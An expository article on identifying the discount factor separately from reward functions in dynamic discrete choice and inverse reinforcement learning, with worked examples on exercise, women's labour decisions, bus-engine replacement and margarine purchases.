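# Separating time preference from values when learning rewards from behaviour

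## Rewards and discounting in one model of choice

Economists and computer scientists both try to infer what people value from what they choose. This is harder when an action's drawbacks come now and its benefits come later. For example, a person who skips exercise may care little about health, or they may care about it a good deal but give a benefit that is months away only a fraction of the weight they give to a quiet evening tonight. An observer sees the same choice in either case.

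The difference matters when conditions change. If a new programme made the benefits of exercise arrive sooner, a person who discounts the future heavily would exercise more, but a person who doesn't care about health would not. The difference also matters for software that plans on the person's behalf, because if the software treats impatience as indifference, it will leave health out of its plans.

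One way around the problem is to measure impatience separately. In *Association between time preference, present-bias and physical activity*, a field experiment with 176 employees, participants who made more impatient choices over real money also did less physical activity. *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve such associations from ten studies. But the money choices are a second source of data. A system that has only the exercise log must infer both the value of health and the discounting from the same behaviour, so it needs a model of how the two combine.

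Two fields model choice using both rewards and discounting. In the economists' version, called dynamic discrete choice, a person repeatedly picks one of several actions, and each choice depends on current reward, discounted future value and random noise. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to untried policies, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from observed behaviour in a decision process, mostly so that they can use the rewards to train machines. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

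### The parts of the model

Time passes in periods, such as days. At the start of each period, the person is in a state x, which includes everything the observer records that bears on the choice, such as the person's fitness, the weather and the day of the week. The person then takes one action, k, from a short list. The action brings a reward (economists say utility), u_k(x), which is what the person gets from it in that period, before any later consequences. It also sets the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each possible next state x′. For example, exercise may have a negative reward because it is tiring and dull, but still raise the chance of being fit tomorrow.

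The discount factor, γ, is the weight on next period's reward relative to this period's. It lies between 0 and 1 and compounds over time, so a reward ten periods away counts for about 35 percent of the same reward now if γ is 0.9, and about a tenth of one percent if γ is 0.5. Its value depends on the length of the period, since 0.95 a year is the same as roughly 0.996 a month. Many economists quote a discount rate instead, which *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) defines as −ln γ, or about 1 − γ when γ is close to one. A single γ reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction for every period of delay, so it can't represent present bias, an extra penalty on every reward that isn't immediate.

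In principle, γ represents pure time preference, the preference for immediate over delayed utility. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes this from "time discounting", which covers any reason to care less about a later consequence. A person may also want a reward sooner because it may never come, their tastes may change, or they may not live to enjoy it, and a γ estimated from behaviour can include the effects of all of these.

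Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, put the pieces together in a standard way. With γ for the discount factor, the value of an action is

v_k(x) = u_k(x) + γ E[V(x′)]

Here v_k(x) is the total value the person expects from taking action k in state x, now and later. V(x′) is the value of arriving in state x′ and choosing as well as possible from then on. E averages over the possible next states, using the transition probabilities for action k in state x. The second term, γ E[V(x′)], is the continuation value, the expected discounted value of everything after the current period. V(x′) includes its own continuation value, so γ applies again at every later step.

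### From values to choice probabilities

People don't always act the same way in the same state, as they would if they always took the action with the highest v, so the model adds noise. Before each choice, the person draws a random number ε_k for every action, representing influences the observer never sees, such as a passing mood or a sore knee. The person then picks the action with the largest v_k(x) + ε_k.

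The usual assumption is that these draws come from a type-1 extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve also known as the Gumbel, with mean zero and a scale of one. Rewards are then in units of the noise. The main attraction is convenience, because the chance that action k comes out on top has a simple formula:

p_k(x) = exp(v_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(v_j(x))

The sum runs over all the actions on the list. Machine learners call this rule softmax and economists call it multinomial logit. Now pick one action as the reference action, K, divide p_k by p_K and take logarithms. The sum cancels, and what remains is

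ln(p_k(x) / p_K(x)) = v_k(x) − v_K(x)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing k over K, which an observer can get by counting choices. If those are the only two actions, log-odds of 0 mean the person picks each half the time, and log-odds of 1 mean they pick k about 73 percent of the time. The same noise assumption gives a formula for V, V(x) = ln Σ_j exp(v_j(x)). This "log-sum" is a little above the largest v_j(x), because the person chooses after seeing the noise.

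Noise in an agent's choices helps an observer infer its rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a noiseless optimiser typically uses one action per state, so the observer learns which action is best but not by how much. When choices are noisy, the observer can infer that margin from how often the agent takes each action.

The assumption also has drawbacks. It requires the draws to be independent from one period to the next, so a cold that keeps someone indoors for a week violates it unless the recorded state includes the cold. Researchers also have to assume the shape of the noise, because choice data cannot confirm it.

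The log-odds depend only on differences in value, so adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state would not change anyone's behaviour. Researchers therefore usually set the reward of the reference action to zero. Abbring and Daljord also adopt this convention, but warn that it can change the model's predictions under new conditions, even though no choice data could refute it.

Substituting the value equation into the log-odds formula, with E_k and E_K for the averages under each action, gives

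ln(p_k(x) / p_K(x)) = [u_k(x) − u_K(x)] + γ (E_k[V(x′)] − E_K[V(x′)])

So the one number that the observer can count is the sum of a difference in current rewards and a discounted difference in prospects.

### A two-period case by hand

Suppose Ana has two days. On the first day, she can exercise for a reward of −1 or rest for a reward of 0. If she exercises, she will be fit on the second day with probability 0.8; if she rests, the probability is 0.3. On the second day, she can stay at home for a reward of 0 or go for a hill walk, which has a reward of 2 if she is fit and −2 if she isn't. Her γ is 0.5.

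Start at the end. Nothing follows the second day, so values there are just rewards, and the log-sum formula gives

V(fit) = ln(e² + e⁰) = 2.13

V(unfit) = ln(e⁻² + e⁰) = 0.13

Then the first day:

v(exercise) = −1 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 2.13 + 0.2 × 0.13) = −0.14

v(rest) = 0 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 2.13 + 0.7 × 0.13) = 0.36

The difference is −0.50. Ana's odds of exercising are therefore e to the power −0.50, or about 0.61 to 1, so she exercises 38 percent of the time.

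Ben faces the same two days but cares less about fitness. A hill walk is worth 1.25 to him when he is fit and −1.25 when he isn't. He is also more patient, with a γ of 0.8. The same steps give him a V of 1.50 when fit and 0.25 when unfit. Exercise then has a value of 0.00 and rest a value of 0.50. The difference is again −0.50, so Ben also exercises 38 percent of the time.

If the fitness and the hill walk came on the same day as the exercise, no discounting would apply, and Ana would exercise 50 percent of the time and Ben 41 percent. An observer who had seen only their first days would have no reason to predict a difference.

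Their choices on the second day do differ. When fit, Ana takes the walk 88 percent of the time and Ben 78 percent. No future is left to discount, so that gap can only come from rewards. But separating rewards from discounting this way requires a last day, which the standard model in both fields doesn't have. It also assumes that staying at home is worth the same to a fit person as to an unfit one. If being fit were pleasant even at home, the second-day choices would not reflect that part of its value.

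### Two fields, one model

Entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning also leads to softmax, but without private noise. The person chooses a probability for each action and gets a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. The bonus is the entropy of the choice, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two set-ups coincide. In a given state, the person chooses probabilities p_k to maximise Σ p_k v_k − Σ p_k ln p_k. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, makes ln p_k equal to v_k plus a constant that is the same for every action. So p_k is proportional to exp(v_k), which is softmax. Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives a maximum of ln Σ exp(v_k), the same log-sum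 that the economists get by averaging over private noise. Since V is the same function of the v's in both cases, the value equation is also the same.

An exact match requires noise with mean zero and scale one in the economists' model, and an entropy bonus with weight one in the other. Under those conditions, a given reward function and γ produce the same values, choice probabilities and distribution of recorded behaviour in both models. If the noise has a different mean, all the values shift by a constant and the choices do not change. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) had stated the same equivalence a year earlier.

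| Here | Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| reward, u_k(x) | per-period utility or payoff | reward, r(s, a) |
| discount factor, γ | usually β or δ | usually γ |
| transition probability | often Q_k(x′ given x) | transition kernel or dynamics |
| choice probability, p_k(x) | conditional choice probability (CCP) | policy, π(a given s) |
| value of an action, v_k(x) | choice-specific value | soft Q-value, Q(s, a) |
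| V(x) | integrated value, log-sum | soft value function |
| source of randomness | private taste shock | entropy bonus |

Two terms in the table are easy to misread because their meanings differ between economics and machine learning. Q means transition probabilities in some economics papers and values in machine learning. "Policy" means a government measure in economics and a rule for choosing actions in machine learning.

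The fields still disagree about how to interpret the randomness in people's choices. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and prefer the economists' reading, in which a surprising choice reflects a real reward that the observer didn't see. Behavioural data can't settle this, because both readings imply the same data.

Some popular methods fall outside the match in ways that matter for discounting. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an early probabilistic version, uses softmax but computes the values as though the person would never face noise again, so Rawat and Rust class it as a model of mistakes. Cao and colleagues find a more serious problem in the many maximum-entropy methods that score a whole sequence of actions by its summed reward. By their analysis, these methods tacitly treat the person as myopic, so the log-odds equal just the difference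 in current rewards. These methods therefore cannot learn time preference from the data, because they already assume it.

### What unlimited data would settle

Ana and Ben's observer lacks what is called identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines identification in terms of everything one could learn from an unlimited amount of a given type of data. If that knowledge, together with the model, leaves only one possible value for a quantity, the quantity is point identified. If it rules out some values but leaves several, the quantity is set identified, and the remaining values form the identified set. If it rules out nothing, identification has failed.

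Lewbel illustrates the middle case with household budgets. Suppose a survey records only the share of spending that goes on food, and the average is 30 percent. The average share for clothing must then lie between 0 and 70 percent. Surveying more households would make the food average, and therefore the upper limit for clothing, more precise, but it would not narrow the range any further because the survey doesn't record spending on clothing.

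The exercise log has the same problem. A hundred first days would give an estimate of Ana's exercise rate accurate to within about ten percentage points, and a million would give one accurate to within about a tenth of a point. Ben's rate is the same, so the extra precision doesn't help tell them apart. In the general model, unlimited records of states and actions reveal only the exact choice probabilities and transition probabilities.

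In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) count the equations and unknowns in a model without a last period. With J states and K actions, the model has 2JK equations in 2JK + J + 1 unknowns. For two states and two actions, there are eight equations and eleven unknowns. Setting the reward of the reference action to zero in both states removes two unknowns, which still leaves one more unknown than equations. Recording more choices does not change this count. Without a further restriction, a suitable reward function can fit the same choices at any γ.

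When many reward functions fit a person's behaviour, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm still picks one, using a rule that may have little to do with the person. Most economic studies fix the discount factor in advance, at somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99, according to Hao and colleagues.

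## Why the same behaviour fits every discount factor

Watching Ana on both days would still not determine her γ. Her second-day choices show that arriving fit is worth 2.00 more to her than arriving unfit. Exercise raises her chance of being fit by 0.5, so her log-odds of exercising on the first day equal the reward of exercise plus γ × 0.5 × 2.00. Those log-odds are −0.50, so the reward of exercise must be −0.50 − γ. The true pair is a γ of 0.5 and a reward of −1, but a γ of 0 with a reward of −0.5 predicts the same choices on both days, and so does a γ of 0.9 with a reward of −1.4.

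Ana's case illustrates a general result that John Rust stated in 1994. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what the data leave undetermined. The observer has to supply γ, the shape of the noise, and the rewards of the reference action now and later. For any choice of these, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions reproduces the choice probabilities. Two observers who supply different values will both fit the data perfectly but disagree about the rewards. As Ana's case suggests, knowing that the problem has a last period does not by itself resolve the ambiguity.

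### A recipe for fitting any γ

The proof constructs the rewards. Abbring and Daljord give a version for the model without a last period, and anyone who has the choice and transition probabilities can carry out the construction.

1. Pick any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Set the reward of the reference action, K, to zero in every state.

2. Find the value of arriving in each state. The denominator of softmax is exp(V(x)), so ln p_K(x) = v_K(x) − V(x). Since K has no current reward, v_K(x) is just γ E_K[V(x′)]. Putting the two together gives

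V(x) = −ln p_K(x) + γ E_K[V(x′)]

3. Find the value of every other action from how often the person takes it: v_k(x) = V(x) + ln p_k(x).

4. Subtract the continuation value. What is left is the current reward: u_k(x) = v_k(x) − γ E_k[V(x′)].

Step 2 has one equation and one unknown for each state, and it has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The term −ln p_K(x) is what the person gains from being free to choose something other than K. It is close to zero in states where they nearly always choose K and large in states where they rarely do. V(x) is the discounted sum of these gains over all future periods, along the path the person would follow by always choosing K.

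We can check that the rewards fit by running the model forwards. Step 4 makes the value equation hold. The log-sum of the values in step 3 is V(x) + ln Σ p_k(x), which equals V(x) because the probabilities add up to one. Softmax then gives exp(v_k(x) − V(x)), which is p_k(x), the probability the observer started with. This holds for any γ the observer chooses at the start. Magnac and Thesmar's proof also covers other noise distributions, with only the logarithms changing, as long as the observer specifies the distribution in advance.

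So a good fit is not evidence for a particular γ. Nor is it evidence for the model, because the unrestricted model can fit any choice data, as Abbring and Daljord point out. Testing on held-out choices does not distinguish between values of γ either, because every γ gives the same predicted probabilities and therefore the same score.

### The recipe on a labour example

Abbring and Daljord illustrate their paper with a small model of women's decisions to work, a simplified version of Zvi Eckstein and Kenneth Wolpin's 1989 model. A woman is at one of three levels: novice, learning worker or seasoned worker. Each period she chooses whether to work. If she works and is not yet seasoned, she moves up a level with probability 0.75. If she does not work and is not a novice, she drops a level with probability 0.5. Otherwise her level stays the same.

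Staying out has a reward of zero. Working has a reward of −0.5 for novices and learning workers, and 0.5 for seasoned workers. The discount factor γ is 0.8. With these values, novices work 44 percent of the time, learning workers 56 percent and seasoned workers 71 percent.

Now suppose an observer has only those three percentages and the transition probabilities, and guesses that γ is 0.5. Staying out is the reference action. The values of −ln p_K, from the unrounded shares, are 0.574 for novices, 0.818 for learning workers and 1.229 for seasoned workers. A novice who stays out remains a novice, so step 2 gives

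V(novice) = 0.574 + 0.5 × V(novice) = 1.15

The same step for the other two levels gives 1.47 for learning workers and 2.13 for seasoned workers. For a learning worker, the value of working is 1.47 + ln 0.56, or 0.89. If she works, she stays at her level with probability 0.25 and becomes seasoned with probability 0.75, so her continuation value is 0.5 × (0.25 × 1.47 + 0.75 × 2.13) = 0.98. The reward of working must be 0.89 − 0.98, or −0.09.

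Repeating this for each level and for four values of γ gives the following rewards from work:

| Assumed γ | Novice | Learning | Seasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.09 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 (the truth) | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | −0.59 | −0.84 | 0.31 |

Every row reproduces the three percentages exactly. The rewards fall as γ rises because a patient woman has more reason to work for the sake of her future, so the observer can explain the same behaviour by assuming she enjoys work less now. The drop is largest for learning workers because their choice affects their future most. Working will probably make them seasoned, and staying out may move them down a level.

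For learning workers, even the sign changes at a γ of about 0.4. An observer who assumes a lower γ concludes that they like the work, while one who assumes a higher γ concludes that they put up with it. The first row illustrates a point that Magnac and Thesmar credit to the economist Charles Manski: someone who ignores the future entirely could do anything a forward-looking person does.

Software can still return a single estimate of γ from data like these if its author has restricted the form of the reward function. The estimate depends on that restriction, which may be wrong. Suppose an analyst assumes that the reward of work rises by equal steps from novice to learning to seasoned. No γ makes the steps equal, but a γ of 0 comes closest, with steps of 0.49 and 0.65. At the true γ of 0.8, the steps are 0 and 1. The analyst would probably report that these women ignore the future. A correct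 restriction can give a much better estimate. In this example, knowing that novices and learning workers get the same reward from work is enough to identify the true γ.

### Which uses of a learned reward need γ

All the rows fit equally well, and for some purposes it doesn't matter which is right. The table below shows the predicted percentage of learning workers who work when an analyst uses each γ with the rewards inferred under it.

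| Conditions | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 (the truth) | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| A surprise bonus of 0.5 for working, today only | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Work stops affecting experience | 56 | 48 | 38 | 30 |
| A permanent bonus of 0.5 for seasoned workers who work | 56 | 61 | 69 | 76 |

The prediction in the first line is safe by construction because it is just the observed choice probabilities, so it hardly needs a reward function. The same is true of forecasts that combine those probabilities with the existing transition probabilities, such as how many of today's novices will be seasoned in ten periods.

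Copying behaviour is safe for the same reason. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone and using it to find out what they want. A false reward function is good enough for imitation if it leads to the right actions, but not for learning a person's preferences.

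The surprise bonus does not change continuation values, so it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of working, whatever mixture of current reward and continuation value produced them. The bonus must be unexpected and not repeated, because if the women had seen it coming or thought it would come again, their continuation values would have changed too.

The third line describes a world where experience changes in the same way whether or not a woman works, perhaps because employers now promote people by age. The two continuation values are then equal and cancel, so the log-odds of working are just the reward of work. An analyst who assumed a γ of 0 would predict no change among learning workers. One who assumed 0.95 would predict that their share falls by almost half, to 30 percent, when the correct figure is 38 percent.

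Predictions about the permanent bonus err in the opposite direction. Workers who are still learning don't receive it yet, so it can affect them only through their prospects, and the more patient they are, the more they respond. An observer who doesn't know γ therefore can't predict the bonus's effect, even though a permanent subsidy seems like the easiest kind of policy to predict. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2015), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the effect of a subsidy that adds a fixed amount to rewards is identified even when the observer can't tell what the reference action is worth, whereas the effect of new transition probabilities generally is not. But they assume γ is known.

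Planning on someone's behalf is even riskier. Suppose software must decide whether to book a learning worker for shifts that no longer build experience. It would not book her if it used her true rewards, but it would if it used rewards inferred at a γ of 0, because the work itself then appears to be worth 0.24 to her.

Software can also make mistakes when nothing has changed, if it infers rewards under one γ and plans with another. Suppose it infers rewards with a γ of 0, so that its estimate of the current reward includes the future benefits of experience. If it then plans with a γ of 0.95, it counts those benefits twice. Following the same softmax rule, it would have learning workers work 80 percent of the time and novices 64 percent, while the women themselves choose 56 and 44 percent.

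A planner also needs γ to decide how much to spend on someone. A course that instantly turned a learning worker into a seasoned one would predictably lead her to work 71 percent of the time, like other seasoned workers. The course's value to her is much less certain because it depends on γ. It is worth 0.41 units of reward if γ is 0, 0.96 if γ is 0.8 and 1.20 if γ is 0.95. A planner choosing between the course and an immediate benefit worth 0.7 would therefore pick the course at the two higher values of γ, but not at 0.

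### Fixing γ in advance

*Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Lau, 2024) reports that economists who fix the discount factor γ usually take the value from related papers, base it on a relevant rate of return, or simply pick something above 0.9.

A rate of return is a reasonable guide for a firm that can borrow and lend at that rate and cares only about profit, but a poor guide to how someone weighs a tiring afternoon against better health next year, which they can't trade on any market. Copying values from related papers makes results easier to compare, but adds no evidence if those values were also chosen by convention. The usual range may well be too high for many people. Hao and colleagues note that studies that estimate the discount factor often get values below it. Lau cites one study of consumer goods in which estimates ran from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for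 peanut butter, which makes it hard to defend any single default.

In inverse reinforcement learning, too, the usual procedure is to choose discount factors from domain knowledge and then learn the reward function with those values held fixed, according to Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They study several experts who discount differently but share one reward function, which depends only on the state. Under these restrictions, the analyst can sometimes detect a wrong set of discount factors because no reward function fits all the experts at once. Otherwise, a reward function does fit and is unique up to a constant, but it may not be the true one, and the analyst gets no warning of this.

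*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that an algorithm needs exactly the right γ to guarantee that the learned rewards have the same optimal behaviour as the true ones, but suggested that a small error would presumably do little damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) then showed that, for the standard models, some true reward functions lead to badly wrong inferences however small the error in γ.

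The same behaviour fits every discount factor because of potential shaping, a change to the reward function that leaves behaviour the same at one discount factor but can alter it at another. The analyst attaches any number φ(x) to each state x and adds γφ(x′) − φ(x) to the reward for moving from x to x′. If the person discounts at γ, the γφ(x′) added at one step is cancelled, after discounting, by the −φ(x′) at the next, so their choices don't change. But if the analyst shapes with a γ of 0.95 and the person discounts at 0.94, an extra reward of 0.01 × φ(x′) remains at every step. If φ is 100 for some state, the person gets an extra reward of 1 for reaching it, twice the reward of a seasoned worker's job. The analyst can make this extra reward as large as they like by choosing a larger φ.

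This is a worst case, so we can infer little from it about typical cases. It also depends on leaving every reward free. Any shaping that changes the other rewards would also change the reward of the reference action in at least one state, so an analyst who knows that this reward is zero everywhere can rule out the worst case. In the labour example, where this reward is zero, the inferred rewards change smoothly with γ. But analysts usually set it to zero only by convention, and some of the ambiguity this hides would remain even if they knew γ exactly.

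### What sensitivity analysis can rescue

Researchers who fix γ often check their results by re-estimating the model at a few other values. Lau notes that one round of estimation can take days or weeks, so they typically try about three values close to the original. In the labour example, such a check could easily make a wrong result look robust. An analyst who used 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 would find that the reward that learning workers get from work ranges from −0.71 to −0.96. If work stopped affecting experience, the predicted share who work would range from 33 down to 28 percent. The true share, 38 percent, is outside this range because the true γ is outside the range the analyst tried.

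Lau offers two methods that need less computation. The first calculates how fast an estimate changes as γ moves away from its fixed value. It requires solving only one set of linear equations, and readers who prefer another γ can use the slope to adjust the result without re-estimating. This works well for small changes in γ. In the labour example, the slope at 0.95 is about −2.8, so increasing γ by 0.01 lowers the learning workers' reward by about 0.028. Extrapolating to 0.9 gives −0.70, very close to the correct −0.71, but extrapolating to 0.5 gives 0.40, whereas the recipe gives −0.09.

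The second method bounds rewards across the whole range of γ. Lau derives conditions under which a reward only rises or only falls as γ increases, so estimates at the two ends of the range bound the reward at every γ in between. The simplest case is a model whose reference action resets the state, as in Rust's study of a manager deciding when to replace bus engines. Each reward is then linear in γ, so estimates at two values of γ determine it.

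Predictions about new conditions are harder to bound because they may not rise or fall steadily with γ, even when the rewards do. Lau proposes searching directly for the largest and smallest predictions that any γ in the range allows.

In the labour example, learning workers' reward from work happens to fall steadily, from 0.24 to −0.99, as γ goes from 0 towards 1. If work stopped affecting experience, the share of them who work would therefore be between 56 and 27 percent. No value of γ implies an increase, so an official could rule out the change drawing more of them into work. But the range is too wide to budget for the number who would leave, which could be anywhere from none to about half of those now working.

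## Exclusion restrictions: changing the future while the present stays fixed

To narrow that range, the official would need to know more about the rewards than the choices reveal. Knowing that two situations differ only in what comes later can be enough. A driver who collects points on a card towards a gift gets the same petrol whether the card is nearly empty or nearly full. If drivers buy more often as the gift gets closer, the gift is the likely reason, and the size of the change depends on how heavily they discount it. Economists call this kind of assumption, that some variable changes a person's prospects but not the current reward of an action, an exclusion restriction.

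Many applied studies had relied on this intuition informally before Abbring and Daljord expressed it as an equation. They found that an exclusion restriction narrows down γ less than economists had assumed. One restriction usually leaves only a short list of possible values, but there may be more than one.

### An equation with γ as the only unknown

With the reward of the reference action K set to zero, the log-odds equation becomes

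L(x) = u_k(x) + γ G(x)

Here L(x) is the log-odds of choosing k over K, and G(x) is how much choosing k instead of K raises E[V(x′)], the expected value of the person's next state. The observer doesn't know u_k(x) or γ, but G(x) adds no further unknown because step 2 of the recipe gives V for any γ.

Now suppose action k has the same reward in two states, a and b. Subtracting one state's equation from the other's removes the reward:

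L(a) − L(b) = γ [G(a) − G(b)]

This is Abbring and Daljord's moment condition. The left side is the change in behaviour between the two states, and the right side is the change that a given γ predicts. A value of γ fits the data and satisfies the restriction if and only if it makes the two sides equal.

In the labour example, working has the same reward for novices and learning workers. Learning workers' log-odds of working are 0.49 higher, so the difference in how much working improves the two groups' prospects, multiplied by γ, has to account for the whole gap. For a γ of 0.5, the recipe gave values of 1.15, 1.47 and 2.13 for arriving as a novice, a learning worker and a seasoned worker. Working improves a learning worker's prospects by 0.65, since she will probably become seasoned and can no longer slip back. It improves a novice's by only 0.24. The difference is 0.41, which multiplied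 by γ gives 0.21, less than half of the 0.49 the observer has to explain.

Repeating this for other values of γ gives:

| Assumed γ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted difference in log-odds | 0 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Left for rewards to explain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.25 |

The last row shows the inferred reward of work for learning workers minus that for novices, under each γ. The difference is zero only at 0.8, the true value. So knowing that work has the same reward for both groups is enough to determine γ, without any information about patience.

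The two rewards can differ, as long as the observer knows by how much. If they differ by 0.2, for example, subtracting 0.2 from the left side gives a condition that works just as well. The restriction can also link two different actions, or fix a single reward at a known value, such as a firm's profit in some market.

### Magnac and Thesmar's simpler equation

Since V(x) is a discounted sum of the gains −ln p_K, the right side of the moment condition is a sum too:

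L(a) − L(b) = c₁γ + c₂γ² + c₃γ³ + …

The observer can compute every c from the choice and transition probabilities. The first, c₁, is the amount by which choosing k now instead of K raises next period's expected gain in state a, minus the same amount in state b. c₂ is the corresponding difference for the gain two periods ahead, if the person chooses K in between, and so on. In the labour example, the series starts 0.247, 0.215, 0.153, 0.100.

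Magnac and Thesmar had proposed an equation with only the first term:

L(a) − L(b) = c₁γ

The advantage of this equation is that it is linear, so unless c₁ is zero, it has exactly one solution, which is the change in log-odds divided by c₁. To remove the other terms, though, they had to assume that an action has the same "current value" in both states. They used this term for the value of taking k now and K next period, and then choosing freely, minus the value of taking K in both periods and then choosing freely, so it includes more than the action's current reward.

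For a learning worker, the current value of working compares a year of work followed by a year out with two years out. At the true γ, this value is 0.29 higher for her than for a novice, even though both get the same reward from working, because a year of work will probably make her seasoned and she may keep that experience through a year off. An observer who equated the two current values would have to set γ to 0.49 divided by 0.247, or about 2, which would make next year count twice as much as this year.

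An assumption about current values is hard to defend, because current values depend on later rewards and on γ itself, and few natural experiments change a person's prospects without also changing current values. Applied researchers have often overlooked the difference between restricting current values and restricting current rewards. Abbring and Daljord quote a 2016 study by Bayer and colleagues of where households choose to live, which relied on a neighbourhood's past amenities. These help to predict the neighbourhood's future but don't affect what living there is like now. The study cited Magnac and Thesmar for the claim that this identifies the model, but the restriction it described was on current rewards, which on its own only narrows γ to a set.

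### Does the variable change what is at stake?

An exclusion restriction can be true and still useless. If the variable doesn't change any part of the future that a person's choice could affect, that person will behave the same way in both states however patient they are, and the observer will learn nothing about their patience.

The rank condition rules this out. For Magnac and Thesmar's equation, it requires that c₁ isn't zero, which means that moving from one state to the other must change how much today's action affects next period's gain from being free to choose. It isn't enough for the variable to help predict the next state, because if the gain is the same in every state, it doesn't matter which one the person reaches.

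A variable can help to predict the future without entering the present reward and still fail to identify γ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) gives an example in which households buy one of four brands of margarine or some other spread. A household's reward from a brand depends on that brand's price and on which brand of margarine it last bought. Rival brands' prices do not enter this reward, but they help to predict next week's prices. Suppose a household last bought brand 1 and is choosing between brand 1 and the other spread. It remains loyal to brand 1 either way, because only a margarine purchase can change its loyalty. Its prospects are therefore the same under both choices, whatever the rivals charge, so every c is zero and all values of γ fit. This choice is informative only for households loyal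 to a different brand.

The same thing happens with firms that can enter and leave a market for free. They can ignore the future and compare this period's profit with zero, so their decisions carry no information about γ. Abbring and Daljord need a positive entry cost to infer γ from when firms enter.

Suppose people behave identically in two states that differ in what is at stake next period. A γ of 0 explains this, and if c₁ isn't zero, no other value close to 0 does. A much larger γ might still fit if later terms cancel the first, so the observer has to check for that.

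The full moment condition can also identify the discount factor when c₁ is zero. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, the two states offer the same prospects one period ahead and differ only after that. Magnac and Thesmar's equation has no solution in this example, while the full condition has exactly one, a discount factor of 0.90.

### One restriction, two answers

In the labour example, every c is positive, so the predicted difference in log-odds keeps rising with γ and can match the observed difference at only one value of γ. When the c's have different signs, the predicted difference can rise and then fall.

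Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two actions. People choose action 1 half the time in the first state and 49 percent of the time in the second, a difference in log-odds of 0.040. The first term of the series is positive (c₁ = 0.129), but the later terms are negative. As γ increases from zero, the predicted difference rises from zero to about 0.07 near γ = 0.75, then falls. It equals 0.040 at two values of γ, 0.34 and 0.95.

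Both solutions make sense because multiplying γ by the difference between the two states in what the next period offers gives the same product. If γ is 0.34, people care little about the next period, but the difference is about 0.12 units of reward. If γ is 0.95, they care a lot, but the difference is only about 0.04. Magnac and Thesmar's equation gives a single answer here, 0.31. Because this is close to the lower solution, it could easily reassure an analyst whose subjects in fact have a γ of 0.95.

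Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov show that multiplying out the moment condition gives a polynomial in γ whose degree is at most the number of states. The number of solutions therefore can't exceed the number of states, provided that either behaviour differs between the two states or the rank condition holds. Hao and colleagues lower this limit by one, because a γ of exactly 1 always solves the polynomial but isn't allowed in the model. With three states, at most two values can fit, so the example above has the most solutions a three-state model can have. The limit is looser in realistic models. The margarine model has 120 states, so the theorem alone permits up to 119 solutions.

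The answer can also be very sensitive to the data. If people choose action 1 in the second state 48 percent of the time instead of 49, with everything else as before, the observer has to explain a difference of 0.080. But the predicted difference now peaks at about 0.04, so no γ fits, whereas two did before. Estimating a share near one half to within a percentage point takes roughly ten thousand choices in that state.

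### When only one answer is possible

The easiest cases are decisions that erase the effects of the past. In Rust's bus model, where each period is a month, replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero. If the manager replaces the engine next month, its earlier mileage and his choice this month make no difference from then on. With replacement as the reference action, every term after the first cancels. The current value of keeping the engine then equals the current reward for keeping it, apart from a constant, and Magnac and Thesmar's equation is correct.

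Suppose running a bus costs the same this month at two different mileages. A month later, a bus that started at the lower mileage will have a mileage at which the manager replaces 10 percent of engines, and one that started at the higher mileage will have a mileage at which he replaces 20 percent. The gains from being free to keep the engine are −ln 0.10, or 2.30, and −ln 0.20, or 1.61, so their difference, c₁, is 0.69. If the manager's log-odds of keeping the engine are 0.66 higher at the lower starting mileage, γ is 0.66 / 0.69, or about 0.95 a month.

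The first sentence of that calculation is its weak point, because mileage is the only state in Rust's model and engines with higher mileage presumably cost more to run. The restriction holds only if the cost curve is flat between the two mileages, and Abbring and Daljord themselves call the restriction questionable here.

Problems in which stopping is final work the same way, as does their model of a firm that enters and leaves a market whose profits it can't influence. If leaving costs nothing, a firm that is out of the market next period is in the same position whether or not it served the market this period.

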